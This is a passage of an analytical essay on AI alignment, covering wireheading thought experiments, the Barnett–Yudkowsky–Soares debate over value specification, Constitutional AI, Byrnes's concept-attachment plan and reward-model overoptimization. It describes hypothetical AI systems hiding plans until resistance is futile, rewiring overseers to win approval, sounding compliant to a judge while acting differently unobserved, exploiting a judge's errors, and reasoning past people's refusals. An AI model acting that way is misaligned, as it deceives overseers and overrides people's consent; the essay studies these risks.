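A machine whose goal is to maximize the meter reading can accept both "the drip gives the highest meter reading" and "people would hate the drip" without contradiction, because both can be true. If its goal is instead to do what the programmers meant, "the drip is what they meant" conflicts with the programmers' protests, and a sensible machine would reject that claim. So Loosemore is right about a machine with the second goal, and his critics are right about a machine with the first. Knowing that a machine is superintelligent doesn't tell us which goal it has.

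The same difficulty affects Loosemore's hopeful closing prediction that a badly designed logical AI would notice its own flaw and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system. (In the LessWrong version he is slightly more cautious and calls the result only "(probably) safer".) A machine that rebuilds itself has to judge the new design by some standard, and the nanny's standard is brain chemistry. It might well adopt a more flexible way of thinking, but it would do so to get better at running the dopamine drip.

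In the LessWrong discussion, Loosemore did propose one mechanism that would help. The machine would check whether each plan gives people a choice or forces something on them, and it would have to survey a sample of people before carrying out any plan that involved force. Yudkowsky had objected to similar checks, arguing that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine required to consult people before acting would rewire them before consulting them.

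That is a fair reply if rewiring somebody counts as an action that needs approval. A critic asked how the designers would find the concept of force inside the machine and make sure it covered cases like psychological manipulation by text alone. Loosemore thought the concept would naturally cover manipulation, because manipulation is linked to deception and harm in the web of constraints. Language models have made this more believable, since they learn such links from text without anyone listing them. Even so, the check works only if the machine's choices depend on the result.

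### Two functions

Some notation makes it easier to see what the machine's choices depend on. Let *a* be an action and *x* a future that might follow it. The system assigns a probability P(x | a) to each future and a score U(x) to each future, and picks the action with the highest expected score:

EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · U(x)

The system also has a model of human judgement, V(x), which predicts the score people would give to *x*. In a happiness maximizer, U is the pleasure meter. Even a perfect V makes no difference to how the system ranks the futures, because V doesn't appear in U.

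V may still influence what the system does, through the probabilities. A system that knows how much people hate electrodes will predict that they would resist if they heard about the plan. If resistance would keep the meter low, the system has a reason to avoid open confrontation and to keep the plan secret until resistance no longer matters. Better knowledge of human values would make this system harder to catch.

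Now let U include both the meter M and people's judgement J, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

U = w × M + (1 − w) × J

Suppose the system predicts J perfectly, so V and J are the same. The three futures compared earlier had meter readings of 6, 8 and 10, and people rated them 5, 9 and 0. They now score as follows.

| Weight on the meter | Today's life | A better life | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
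| 0.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The better life scores 9 − w and electrodes score 10w, so electrodes score higher when w is greater than 9/11, or about 0.82. The system's knowledge of people is equally good in every row. At a weight of 0.8 it gives them the life they want, and at 0.9 it gives them electrodes, even though it correctly predicts that they would score the result at 0.

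Above a weight of 5/6 (about 0.83), people's opinions cannot change this choice. Even if they gave the better life the highest rating, 10, and electrodes the lowest, 0, electrodes would still score higher overall.

A weight that looks safe may not stay safe. If the meter has no upper limit and somebody invents electrodes that push it to 100, the condition becomes 100w > 9 − w, and electrodes score higher at any weight above about 0.09. A designer who had chosen 0.5 to leave a comfortable margin would then have a system that favors electrodes, although neither the weight nor the system's knowledge of people had changed.

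U could also use J as a limit. Suppose the system must reject every future that people would score below 5 and may then choose the highest meter reading among the rest. It would choose the better life, however far new electrodes pushed the meter. V need not be very accurate, since electrodes stay forbidden even if V wrongly gives them 4. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the related argument that, for systems that follow instructions, the motivations that matter most for safety are those that make the system reject rogue behaviour, and that this leaves more room for error than giving a system long-term goals of its own. A limit of 5 still fails if the system can find a terrible future that V scores at 6, but V can be less accurate than it would need to be in a search for the best possible future.

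### Systems with no written goal

Nobody writes a function U into a language model. In post-training, a separate program calculates the reward, and the finished model need not contain a copy of that calculation. The same parameters produce both the model's knowledge of people and its tendencies to act.

A language model is closer to the system Loosemore described than to the logical machines he criticized. Most of his critics assumed that an AI's goal was separate from its knowledge, while he assumed that the two mixed in a single system. A language model has no obvious separation between them, so perhaps its understanding of consent helps shape its choices without anyone having to connect V to U.

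In a long 2023 argument on LessWrong about what GPT-4 had shown, Yudkowsky insisted that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the part that makes predictions. One researcher asked how anyone knew that human preferences were present in GPT-4 only as predictions. When a model is trained to predict text, we know what the training rewarded but not what kind of mechanism it produced. The researcher thought that when developers succeed in training a model to flatter people less, they learn something real about their control over its motivations. Anyone who says that a model merely predicts what caring people would write should be able to say what would look different if it cared.

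Another participant replied that the word "predictor" is literally accurate. The model itself produces only a set of probabilities for the next token. Programmers decide how to pick a token from them, what the resulting text will control and when to run the model again. On this view, if there is an agent with goals, it consists of the model and the software around it. The participant would readily have accepted that a complete emulation of a human brain had preferences, but thought current models process information too differently from a brain to justify the same conclusion.

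Predicting what people value is different from preferring it, even if a model uses the same numbers for both. A model can write a story in which a kindly doctor refuses to switch on Anna's device, and another in which a machine switches it on and calmly explains why. Both stories draw on the same knowledge of how people feel about forced bliss, which leads the doctor to refuse but helps the machine choose soothing words. The knowledge alone doesn't determine which character the model will write. Post-training makes a considerate character much more likely when the model talks to users, and this is the optimists' best argument. Experiments are needed to find out what trained models do when their values and incentives diverge.

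A third position in the same debate is to grant that current models care about people's preferences in whatever sense is needed, and to ask whether more powerful models will do so robustly. Those models would have to care about people's preferences without also caring about something that conflicts with them, such as high scores. They would also have to apply that care correctly in new situations and keep it under much stronger optimization. This seems the most useful way to put the question, because two people can agree on what would count as evidence without agreeing on whether a language model wants anything.

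Even for a system with no written U, "V governs the choice" can have a fairly exact meaning, which is that the choice would change if V changed and everything else stayed the same. Researchers could look inside a model for the pattern of activity that represents "people would hate this", suppress it while the model is choosing among the three futures, and see whether the model now picks electrodes. They would have to state in the story that nobody could resist or complain. Otherwise a system that pursued only the meter reading might also change its answer, because it no longer predicted opposition. The difficult part would be finding a pattern that represents only "people would hate this".

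The software around a language model can also reintroduce a written U. Suppose a company asks a language model for 1,000 plans to raise customers' reported happiness, has a second program estimate the happiness each plan would produce, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate is now U, however the language model would rate the plans. If the model proposes something like electrodes only once in a thousand attempts, there is about a 63% chance that at least one such plan is on the list, and the second program will pick it. So a model that nearly always objects to such plans might not protect the customers, though one that never wrote them would.

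A designer might try to close the gap between knowing what people value and pursuing it by having the system maximize the model's own judgement of good and bad. That proposal needs separate discussion. But a system may give serious weight to human judgement as evidence and still act against it.

### Knowing a judgement and discounting it

A doctor can respect a patient's refusal of an operation without thinking it wise. By contrast, a system whose goal is to do what is really good for people would consult their judgement only because it is usually a good guide, and would stop consulting it wherever it found reason to think it a bad one. De Brigard's experiments already provide one such reason, since he attributes much of people's reluctance to enter an experience machine to status quo bias.

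The philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) examine a more sweeping reason in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. The premises of an evolutionary debunking argument are that natural selection shaped some or all of our values, and that it favours whatever helps us survive and reproduce, whether or not it is morally true. The conclusion is that we aren't justified in holding those values. Dale and Saad compare this to believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discovering that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

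It is easy to make a similar argument about bliss. Ancestors who were content to lie in the sun feeling wonderful would have left fewer children than restless ones, so evolution would have given us a distaste for passive pleasure even if there were nothing wrong with it. A system that accepted this argument could predict perfectly that people would score electrodes at 0, and still regard that score as an outdated product of evolution.

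Suppose a system estimates how good a future is by giving a weight *r* to people's judgement and the rest to its own favourite theory, hedonism, which holds that only pleasure counts. Here *r* plays the part of 1 − w in the earlier example, so the system prefers electrodes once *r* falls below 2/11, or about 18%. It might start with *r* at 50%, read a lot of philosophy and end at 15%. It would then prefer electrodes even though nobody had made a pleasure meter its goal and it had always understood what people wanted.

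A system that applied this argument consistently would have to distrust the meter as well, because evolution also made us enjoy pleasure and dislike pain. Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are extremely controversial, and they consider the ones that attack all our values at once the least plausible. But they don't need the arguments to be sound, because a bad argument could also lead a system to change its values.

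Keeping the arguments away from the system probably wouldn't work. Dale and Saad expect powerful systems to be able to find debunking arguments easily on the internet or reconstruct them. A system might even notice that somebody had removed the arguments from its training data and take this as a sign that they were good. If it first encountered them after release, its values could shift even though developers had tested it thoroughly and approved it.

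Training the system to respond to some debunking arguments creates other problems. Dale and Saad describe a system that learns, as its developers intended, to give up a bias against other species because the bias grew out of tribal instincts. It might then give up the belief that friends and family matter, since that also owes something to tribal instincts. It might also trace its own values to humans, who are products of natural selection and often influence one another by methods that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad point out that training people to pursue a goal sometimes backfires in families, politics and religion, often because they come to think they know better than their trainers, or that the trainers tried to influence them unduly.

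How easily a system could justify overriding people's refusals depends on its goal. If its goal is to do whatever is truly good, every doubt about human judgement gives it less reason to respect a refusal. If its goal is to do what people would want if they were fully informed and rational, it can dismiss a refusal by arguing that a better-informed person would have agreed. A rule against doing things to people without their actual consent is much harder to get around, because the system must obey a refusal even if it thinks the refusal is foolish. The rule would also need to forbid tampering with what people consent to, or the system could change their wishes and then get their permission.

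Dale and Saad think it is better for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because a change in the wrong direction could make almost any powerful system dangerous. They suggest training systems to ask a human before any high-stakes action. They also propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. If all three must agree, one vote against killing somebody is enough to prevent it.

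The hope is that a bad argument that persuades one member will not persuade another, but this requires members who think differently. The polls about the experience machine give some reason to doubt that they do, since models from several companies all gave the same answer and much the same reasons. Three copies of one model with different instructions may be even less diverse.

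## Making the model's judgement of good and bad the goal

A happiness maximizer may predict perfectly what people would think of each future, but it doesn't use this prediction, V, to rank futures. The obvious fix is to score futures by V instead of by the pleasure meter. Bostrom's programmer had no V to use, but a language model may provide one. A program could describe a future to the model, have it rate how good that future would be for the people in it, and use the rating as the number to maximize.

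Matthew Barnett made a careful case for something like this in a 2023 LessWrong post about GPT-4. His claim was about value specification, which means producing a usable function that scores outcomes as people would. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected this to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed it to be easier. He did not say that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he agreed that the people he was criticizing at MIRI, Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, had never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of those values.

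A system can understand human values without giving people a function for judging outcomes, because it might lie or say nothing when asked about one. GPT-4 does answer, and Barnett thought it could tell us which outcomes are good about as well as an average person, in a form that people can read and check. He expected later models to do better and offered to bet against anyone who doubted it.

A commenter named Linch restated the argument by imagining that somebody in 2000 had shown you a 100-line Python program that specified human values perfectly. You would still have had to get a superintelligent AI to optimize for the program's output, but not to work out what to put in the program. Linch thought that by 2023 we had a rougher version of it, stored in GPT-4's weights and about as good as a person at the 85th percentile. Barnett accepted most of this, but said his main point was that developers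 now had an explicit representation of human values that took little compute to run, not that those values had turned out to be simple.

### The repaired maximizer

Of the three futures compared earlier, people gave today's life a score of 5, a better life 9 and electrodes 0. A machine that maximizes a good copy of those scores chooses the better life. Its choice stays the same if somebody invents electrodes that push the pleasure meter to 100, because the meter is no longer part of the score.

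The copy doesn't have to be very good either. The better life scores 4 points higher than today's life, so errors of less than 2 points in each score cannot change the choice. The model would choose electrodes only if it overrated them and underrated the better life by more than 9 points in total. With only three options, an average person's judgement is easily good enough.

The designer still has to word the question. If the program asks whether the people in a future would say they were content, a future where everyone is wired to electrodes may score very well, since those people would probably say yes. If it asks whether people today would choose that future after a full explanation, the score should be close to 0. So a little of the old specification problem remains in the choice of question, but the designer can now deal with it in a sentence of English.

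One commentator thought Barnett had misunderstood the dispute, but agreed that GPT-4's common sense must be at least slightly good news. If GPT-4 had been unable to give moral answers that people found acceptable, the commentator argued, everyone would have treated this as bad news.

### Getting a value into the preferences

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* was about the later step of putting what we value into an AI's preferences. He argued that this process is already unreliable, and that it is harder and more dangerous because people value many things than it would be if we had only one bit of information to put in. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which the machine might use but which don't remove the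 obstacle to building it.

Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was answering a claim that Barnett had explicitly disowned. In Barnett's view, someone may fail to carry out your wishes either because your instructions leave out part of what you want or because the person doesn't want to follow them. He thought MIRI had expected both problems to be hard for AI, and he cited a 2017 talk by Soares as part of his evidence. Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cares about. He also treated designing the objective as a separate job from making the machine pursue it.

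Each side has a good point about the history. MIRI regarded specification as a real difficulty, and its researchers also said repeatedly that understanding a goal isn't the same as having it. MIRI's technical agenda made that last point in almost the same terms as Bensinger's 2013 essay, with contraception as the example.

Another participant summarized the dispute. In this summary, Yudkowsky argues that complicated values are a small target that nobody will hit by chance. Barnett answers that a very short message now points to the target, because it can be code that calls GPT and asks what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate.

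However, a shorter message doesn't necessarily make the right goal more likely. One researcher in the discussion pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. If training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the data, the outcome depends on how simple the intended goal is compared with the alternatives.

Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training will produce it. If describing "what people value" takes 40 bits and "whatever gets high ratings" takes 30, training is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to produce the second. If a better model of the world cuts the descriptions to 20 bits and 10 bits, both goals become much easier to specify, but the ratio is still 1,024. The researcher thought language models might offer some good news, because pure prediction may be a relatively simple goal. He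 thought it might or might not be simpler than the goal of a system that merely plays along during training.

This objection is strongest when a goal has to emerge from training. It is weaker against a program that generates plans, has a language model score them and carries out the highest-scoring one, because the designer defines the score. But the planner may still have tendencies of its own, and the language model must score plans honestly.

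In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett concedes that GPT-4's ethical behaviour could conceivably be fake, and that it might predict human morality without caring about it. But he doesn't think greater intelligence alone is a reason to expect an AI to revolt. If genetically engineered people became cleverer than everyone else, he argues, he would still expect most of them to work within existing institutions. This comparison is reassuring only if the AI already has motives similar to theirs, which Yudkowsky doubts.

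### Phoning a stranger

Bensinger answered that "Dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short message, and nobody thinks it solves much of the alignment problem. Calling a moral philosopher wouldn't solve it either. An optimist therefore has to explain how a language model would help in a way that a phone call wouldn't.

Others in the discussion thought the comparison with a stranger on the telephone was unfair. The stranger knows nothing about the decision, could not take in all the relevant information, and thinks far more slowly than the machine asking for advice. A language model built into the machine could share its knowledge and follow its reasoning as it happened. One participant compared this to having an adviser as clever as you plugged directly into your brain. He admitted that developers could not yet build such a system well, because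 they poorly understood the models' internal workings and had limited control over them.

Barnett's point about cost also applies here. Bensinger's stranger might have judgement as good as a language model's, but would need more than eight years of ordinary working days to judge a million plans, at one a minute for eight hours a day. A language model can judge that many quickly enough for developers to use the results in training.

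A language model that is easy to consult may still have as little information about a plan as the stranger on the telephone. If a planning system sends the model a two-line summary saying that patients will receive a treatment for lasting happiness, without mentioning electrodes, the model cannot object to them. To judge the plan better than the stranger could, the model needs access to the planner's information, and perhaps a way to check that the planner has described the plan fairly.

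Bensinger also asked for concrete examples of how good language skills would help people control a superintelligence. One participant suggested making systems reason in text so that people could read their thoughts. MIRI had been interested in that idea. Bensinger's side agreed that it was worth exploring but did not accept that it solved a major part of the problem.

### What is worth optimizing

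Soares gave the strongest objection to making the model's judgement the goal. He always thought the hard part was finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", which stay good when a very capable system pursues them as far as it can. GPT-4 can tell you what to do if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but he didn't think people's answers to moral dilemmas contain enough information to identify such concepts.

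He recalled an argument of Yudkowsky's in which an AI tests whether its objective is what people value or what they approve of. It builds something that looks good to people but isn't. If people rate it highly and the AI gets its reward, the objective is approval. Forced bliss under a pleasant name would work for this test if it fooled enough of the people giving ratings.

Barnett thought Soares was underestimating GPT-4, which could discuss moral questions much subtler than Alice's flat tyre. He argued that if ordinary people can identify things worth optimizing for, GPT-4 can nearly do so as well. He asked Soares to name something in this area that people could do but models still couldn't do by 2028.

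Soares said that ordinary people cannot do it either, at least not directly and in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimizer. Barnett replied that either no human being can do it or only extraordinary ones can. He added that the view was a little silly if Soares meant that even groups of people could not do it after long deliberation. Soares then explained that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by directing the machine towards whatever people would conclude after proper reflection rather than describing a good future themselves.

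He also made a prediction that he considered only loosely related to the point. He did not expect any of the upcoming models, if trained on nothing written after 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, to come up with this kind of indirect answer. He thought the result would probably be much worse if the machine consulted a language model's picture of a human being instead of actual people, because small mistakes about how people reason could lead to very different conclusions after a great deal of reflection.

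Barnett thought this standard was too high, and higher than the one MIRI had started with. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* refers to the judgements "you would make", which are already in an ordinary person's brain. Yudkowsky also wrote later that when he called alignment lethally difficult, he meant that existing techniques were not on course to deliver even an AI that wasn't almost certain to kill everyone. He did not have perfect alignment with human values in mind.

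Another commenter suspected that Barnett and most of his readers took "human values" to mean what people say when you ask them what they value or what they would do, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would want if they knew more and had thought much longer. Yudkowsky calls this coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 could say what people would answer when asked. The commenter thought that working out what they would want after much more thought was far beyond GPT-4 and about as hard as making new scientific discoveries, and was not sure that it was well defined.

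Barnett granted that a machine running the world on its own might need the reflective answers. But Yudkowsky had recommended starting with machines that carry out limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Such a machine needs to know which side effects people would object to, and Barnett thought GPT-4 was real progress towards that. (Yudkowsky's own estimate was that limiting the task might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".)

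Barnett's lower standard works fairly well for forced bliss, because predicting that people would object to having electrodes put in their brains without their consent doesn't require a complete moral philosophy. The reflective standard could even be riskier here, since it gives a system more room to explain away a refusal. Ordinary people's answers are less helpful for hedonium, which few people have considered.

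Soares's worry about optimization still applies, because a powerful planner would search through far more than three futures for the one the model scores highest, and might find one that the model has badly misjudged.

### From verdicts to rewards

Developers already use language models as judges, mostly during training. The usual method starts with a reward model, a model trained to score outputs so that its scores can serve as reward. Developers build it by taking a trained language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, *r*. The reward model therefore starts with everything the language model has learned, including about people.

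They then show it pairs of answers for which somebody has already picked the better one. The penalty for each pair is

−ln σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives the better answer a score of 2 and the worse one a score of 1, σ is about 0.73 and the penalty is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is about 1.31. Training lowers the penalty, which pushes the better answer's score above the worse one's.

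At first, people picked the better answers. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model does much of this work. The model first answers requests meant to provoke harmful replies. It then criticizes its answers according to principles written in English and rewrites them, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. Next, the trained model gives two answers to each request, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a given principle. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic used no human labels to identify harmful answers, although people still compared answers for helpfulness.

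Suppose a lonely man asks for help. One answer encourages him to ring an old friend, and the other explains how he could stay sedated permanently. If the principle is to respect people's long-term interests, a judge with ordinary knowledge of human values will choose the first. After many such comparisons, the trained model should give answers of that kind more often. Its knowledge of what people value then affects what it does, as the argument against wireheading requires.

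Developers later extended the method. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model partly by having it use written criteria to compare its own answers. Anthropic's 2026 constitution is far longer than the short list of principles the company used in 2022.

The judge's verdict determines which tendencies grow stronger during training, but this does not turn the trained model into a program that maximizes the verdict. More than one tendency can get the same score. For example, a model that respects people's refusals and a model that is good at sounding respectful to the judge might both tell the lonely man to ring his friend, but they could behave differently later, when no judge is scoring their answers.

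The method can also pass on the judge's mistakes. For example, one invented model in the proposed study of Anna approved of giving her a "treatment for lasting happiness" 40% of the time when nobody had asked her. As a judge, it would sometimes reward another model for recommending the treatment. If a model judges its own answers, its answers and judgements may well share the same error, which would then go undetected.

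### Attaching motivation to a concept

In 2023, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, described a different way to connect knowledge with motivation. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns much as the human brain does, which he expects to differ from today's language models. His idea was to find the AGI's concept of human flourishing and make human flourishing its goal.

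In his simplified account of the brain, one part produces thoughts and another gives each thought a positive or negative value. A thought's value is roughly a weighted average of the values of its many pieces. Suppose somebody you admire tells you that the moon is wonderful, and you are suddenly convinced. The value of your concept of the moon goes up, so you now like moon posters, might volunteer for a trip there, and would be appalled by a plan to blow it up.

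Byrnes's plan does something similar to a machine:

1. The machine learns about the world, including from human language, until it has a concept of human flourishing.
2. Developers find the internal activity that goes with the concept, for example by recording what is active when someone in a video uses the words.
3. They set the value of that activity very high, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.
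4. The machine now judges its thoughts and plans largely by how strongly they activate the concept.

If flourishing has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0, a plan in which flourishing carries 70% of the weight scores 7. A plan for electrodes might give flourishing only 10% of the weight and score 1. The machine would then prefer the first plan without consulting an outside judge. But the developers may have misidentified which activity in the model represents flourishing. If the activity they chose represents smiling faces and contented voices, the electrode plan might give it 90% of the weight and score 9.

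Byrnes raised this problem himself. Activity recorded during a video might represent either a person saying "human flourishing" or a video of a person saying it, so developers would have to study the candidate concept carefully before using it. A commenter added that if you cannot tell a genuine smile from a pained one, then in practice you can only care about the upward curve of the lips, whatever you call it. Byrnes replied that a person can value the actual moon without being able to see it. The commenter agreed, but said that you first need a way to represent the moon as more than a white circle.

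Byrnes was less worried that the machine would trick itself into believing that people were flourishing. If the moon were threatened, somebody who loves it would not tape a paper circle to the ceiling and decide to believe that the circle was the moon. They would judge that plan by what they value now, and it does nothing to save the moon. A machine that already had the right concept of flourishing would likewise have no reason to redefine it as bliss and then wire people's brains to produce it.

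Timing the intervention is also difficult, because the machine must already understand flourishing but not yet be able to resist the developers. Afterwards, a machine that valued only flourishing might fail to charge its own batteries. Byrnes suggested letting useful activities gradually acquire some value of their own, but the machine might then come to pursue some of them at the expense of people.

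He chose flourishing over obedience or helpfulness partly because it should be easier to find. A machine can learn about flourishing by watching people. To find the activity that means "I am being sincerely helpful", developers would have to identify a time when the machine was sincerely helpful, and its behaviour might look the same if it were pretending. A concept such as "I am respecting this person's refusal" seems to have the same drawback.

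Wireheading is a particularly hard test for the plan. In ordinary life, joy tends to go with friendship, health and achievement, so one rough concept can cover them all, but electrodes can produce joy without the rest. Byrnes described the general problem as a concept splitting apart when the machine learns more or considers options unlike any it has seen. The machine would then somehow settle on what it cared about, and his plan gave the developers no control over the result. In 2023 he called the plan mediocre and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

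Byrnes was still unhappy with the plan two years later, writing in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that it has severe issues, which may or may not have solutions. He particularly dislikes that it clashes with continuous learning and with stretching concepts to new cases. It also unnerves him that the machine's motives would be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

Byrnes's main alternative is to give the machine a reward function based on human social instincts such as compassion. But those instincts might produce good behaviour only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody has too much power. He now sees the two plans as points on one spectrum and doesn't much like any of it, though he has no better idea.

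### Tractable and solved

The 2026 LessWrong essay that revisits Bostrom's coding problem is more optimistic. It claims that nobody could convey human intentions and values to a computer ten years ago, that people now can, and that the old problem of loading values into a machine has gone "from zero to one".

The essay's evidence covers both understanding and behaviour. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human examples and ratings, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Size alone had not made the larger model good at doing what users wanted. In another example, a child asked a language model where to find the farm that the family dog went to. The model inferred what had really happened to the dog and referred the child to their parents, whereas a genie that followed instructions literally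 would have looked up farms.

According to the essay, the problem is tractable because researchers can now put values into a system and study what happens to them. Before that, they could not investigate how values wear away or whether they carry over to new situations. To solve the problem, they would also have to choose good values, keep them from being erased or overridden, and make them hold across a very wide range of situations and over long periods. The essay adds that deliberate tricks still get past the models' values fairly easily, and that the values sometimes fail without any trick. A model whose context is regularly reset is also the easiest case, because its values only have to last a short time.

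The essay overstates its case when it says that much, if not all, of the older thinking about AI risk assumed nobody could convey values to a computer. Bensinger's argument did not depend on this assumption, and Bostrom had separately considered an AI that understood its makers and ignored them. But the essay is right that Bostrom's programmer is no longer stuck at the first step.

It expects language models to have fairly human values because they learn mainly by imitating human language, but it expects those values to become less human as developers train systems for objectives that have little to do with people. A pleasure meter's reading has a lot to do with people, but it would not be a good training objective even for a system that started as a language model.

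## What strong optimization does to a learned judge

Soares worried that a very capable planner would find futures that its judge rates as good but that aren't. The danger depends on how often the judge is wrong, how many futures the planner considers, and how it chooses among those rated good.

### One mistake in ten thousand

Suppose a planner may carry out a plan only if a language model approves it, and this judge wrongly approves one in 10,000 descriptions of forced bliss. A test on 1,000 such descriptions would have about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes.

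The planner now goes through 100,000 descriptions of forced bliss, different enough that the judge's mistakes are independent. On average, ten pass, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000.

Whether those ten do any harm depends on the planner's goal. Suppose the judge has also approved 40,000 good plans. A planner that picked an approved plan at random would choose forced bliss about once in 4,000 times. One that picked the approved plan with the highest reading on the pleasure meter would choose forced bliss every time, because none of the good plans contains as much pleasure. Although the judge rejected 99,990 of the 100,000 bad plans, the outcome would be the same as if it had rejected none.

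A planner that has no pleasure meter and ranks futures by the judge's rating chooses forced bliss only if the judge rates one of those ten descriptions above everything else, including other overrated futures that have nothing to do with pleasure. Taking the meter out of the goal therefore makes naive wireheading much less likely, unless the judge itself gives too much weight to happiness. It doesn't make the planner safe, because electrodes are only one of many terrible things it might choose.

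The numbers also depend on the judge's mistakes being independent. If the 100,000 descriptions were twenty plans in different words, descriptions of the same plan would tend to pass or fail together, and most searches would find nothing. But a planner that could see the judge's scores would do better than one that wrote descriptions at random, since it could keep rewriting the ones that came closest to passing.

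It also matters whether the judge's mistakes are random. If they are, a second reading of the ten descriptions has only about a 0.1% chance of letting any of them through again. But if the descriptions passed because of something the judge always gets wrong, they will pass again.

### Descriptions and slow changes

A judge of this kind reads a description of a future, and its verdict can be reasonable for the description but wrong for the future. "Everyone reports complete satisfaction, and nobody has asked to leave" could describe a well-run village or a ward full of people with electrodes in their brains. If vague descriptions of forced bliss pass more often than precise ones, the descriptions left at the end of a long search will mostly be vague, even if the planner never intends to deceive the judge.

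A judge can miss a slow change even when every description is accurate. People gave today's life a score of 5 and electrodes a score of 0. Suppose a planner moves people from one to the other in twenty steps, each of which makes life 0.25 points worse: a slightly stronger mood drug, a slightly shorter list of things to do, an implant for those whose drug has stopped working. If the judge compares each step only with the one before, and its comparisons can be off by 0.3 points, it could rate all twenty as small improvements. Comparing the last step with today's life would show a loss of 5 points, which is too large for the judge to miss, but somebody has to know where the steps lead to ask for that comparison.

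Asking the affected people along the way might not help. Many of De Brigard's students were content to stay in a machine when they imagined that they had always lived in it.

### True reward against proxy reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how real quality changes as a system optimizes harder for a learned judge's score. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of its choices to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and used the gold model to score the results.

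The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

To describe how far either method had moved the answers, Gao and his colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an answer that the optimized system gives, divide its new probability by its old one, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this over all the answers the optimized system gives. If every one of them has become ten times as likely as before, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The results fit simple curves when d stands for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold model's average score, with the starting model at 0:

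Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first and β how strongly further optimization works against it. Both depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n selection gives these results:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
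| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. By d = 5 the improvement is gone, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the model's original ones. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only the proxy would think the answers were still improving.

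Gao and his colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. When they then tried 60,000, the formula predicted the outcome well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes training methods that have no separate reward model.

In the invented example, best-of-n selection would need an impractically large number of answers to do serious damage. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further, because each training step starts where the last one ended. With the same constants, its formula peaks at a d of about 55 and returns to zero at about 148, although Gao and his colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

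Random error alone would not produce the decline. Suppose plans have an average true quality of 5, the judge's errors average zero, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. A plan that the judge scores at 9 then has an expected quality of 7, because half of its apparent advantage over the average plan is luck. A plan scored at 11 has an expected quality of 8, so harder selection still helps.

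A fall in quality must have another cause, and Gao and his colleagues mostly blame answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in training, so a proxy may learn to reward length. Optimization will then produce answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. A judge of human lives that had learned to count joy as a sign of a good life could similarly overrate a life in which electrodes produce the joy.

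The experiment is not direct evidence about forced bliss. The language models were answering ordinary instructions, and a gold score of zero means only that the answers were no better than at the start. The gold model could also be wrong about what people want, and the experiment could not detect such an error. Gao and his colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

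### Judges that are larger, or that reason

The proxies in that experiment only output a number. Newer judges are full language models that can reason in writing before giving a verdict, so they might be harder to fool.

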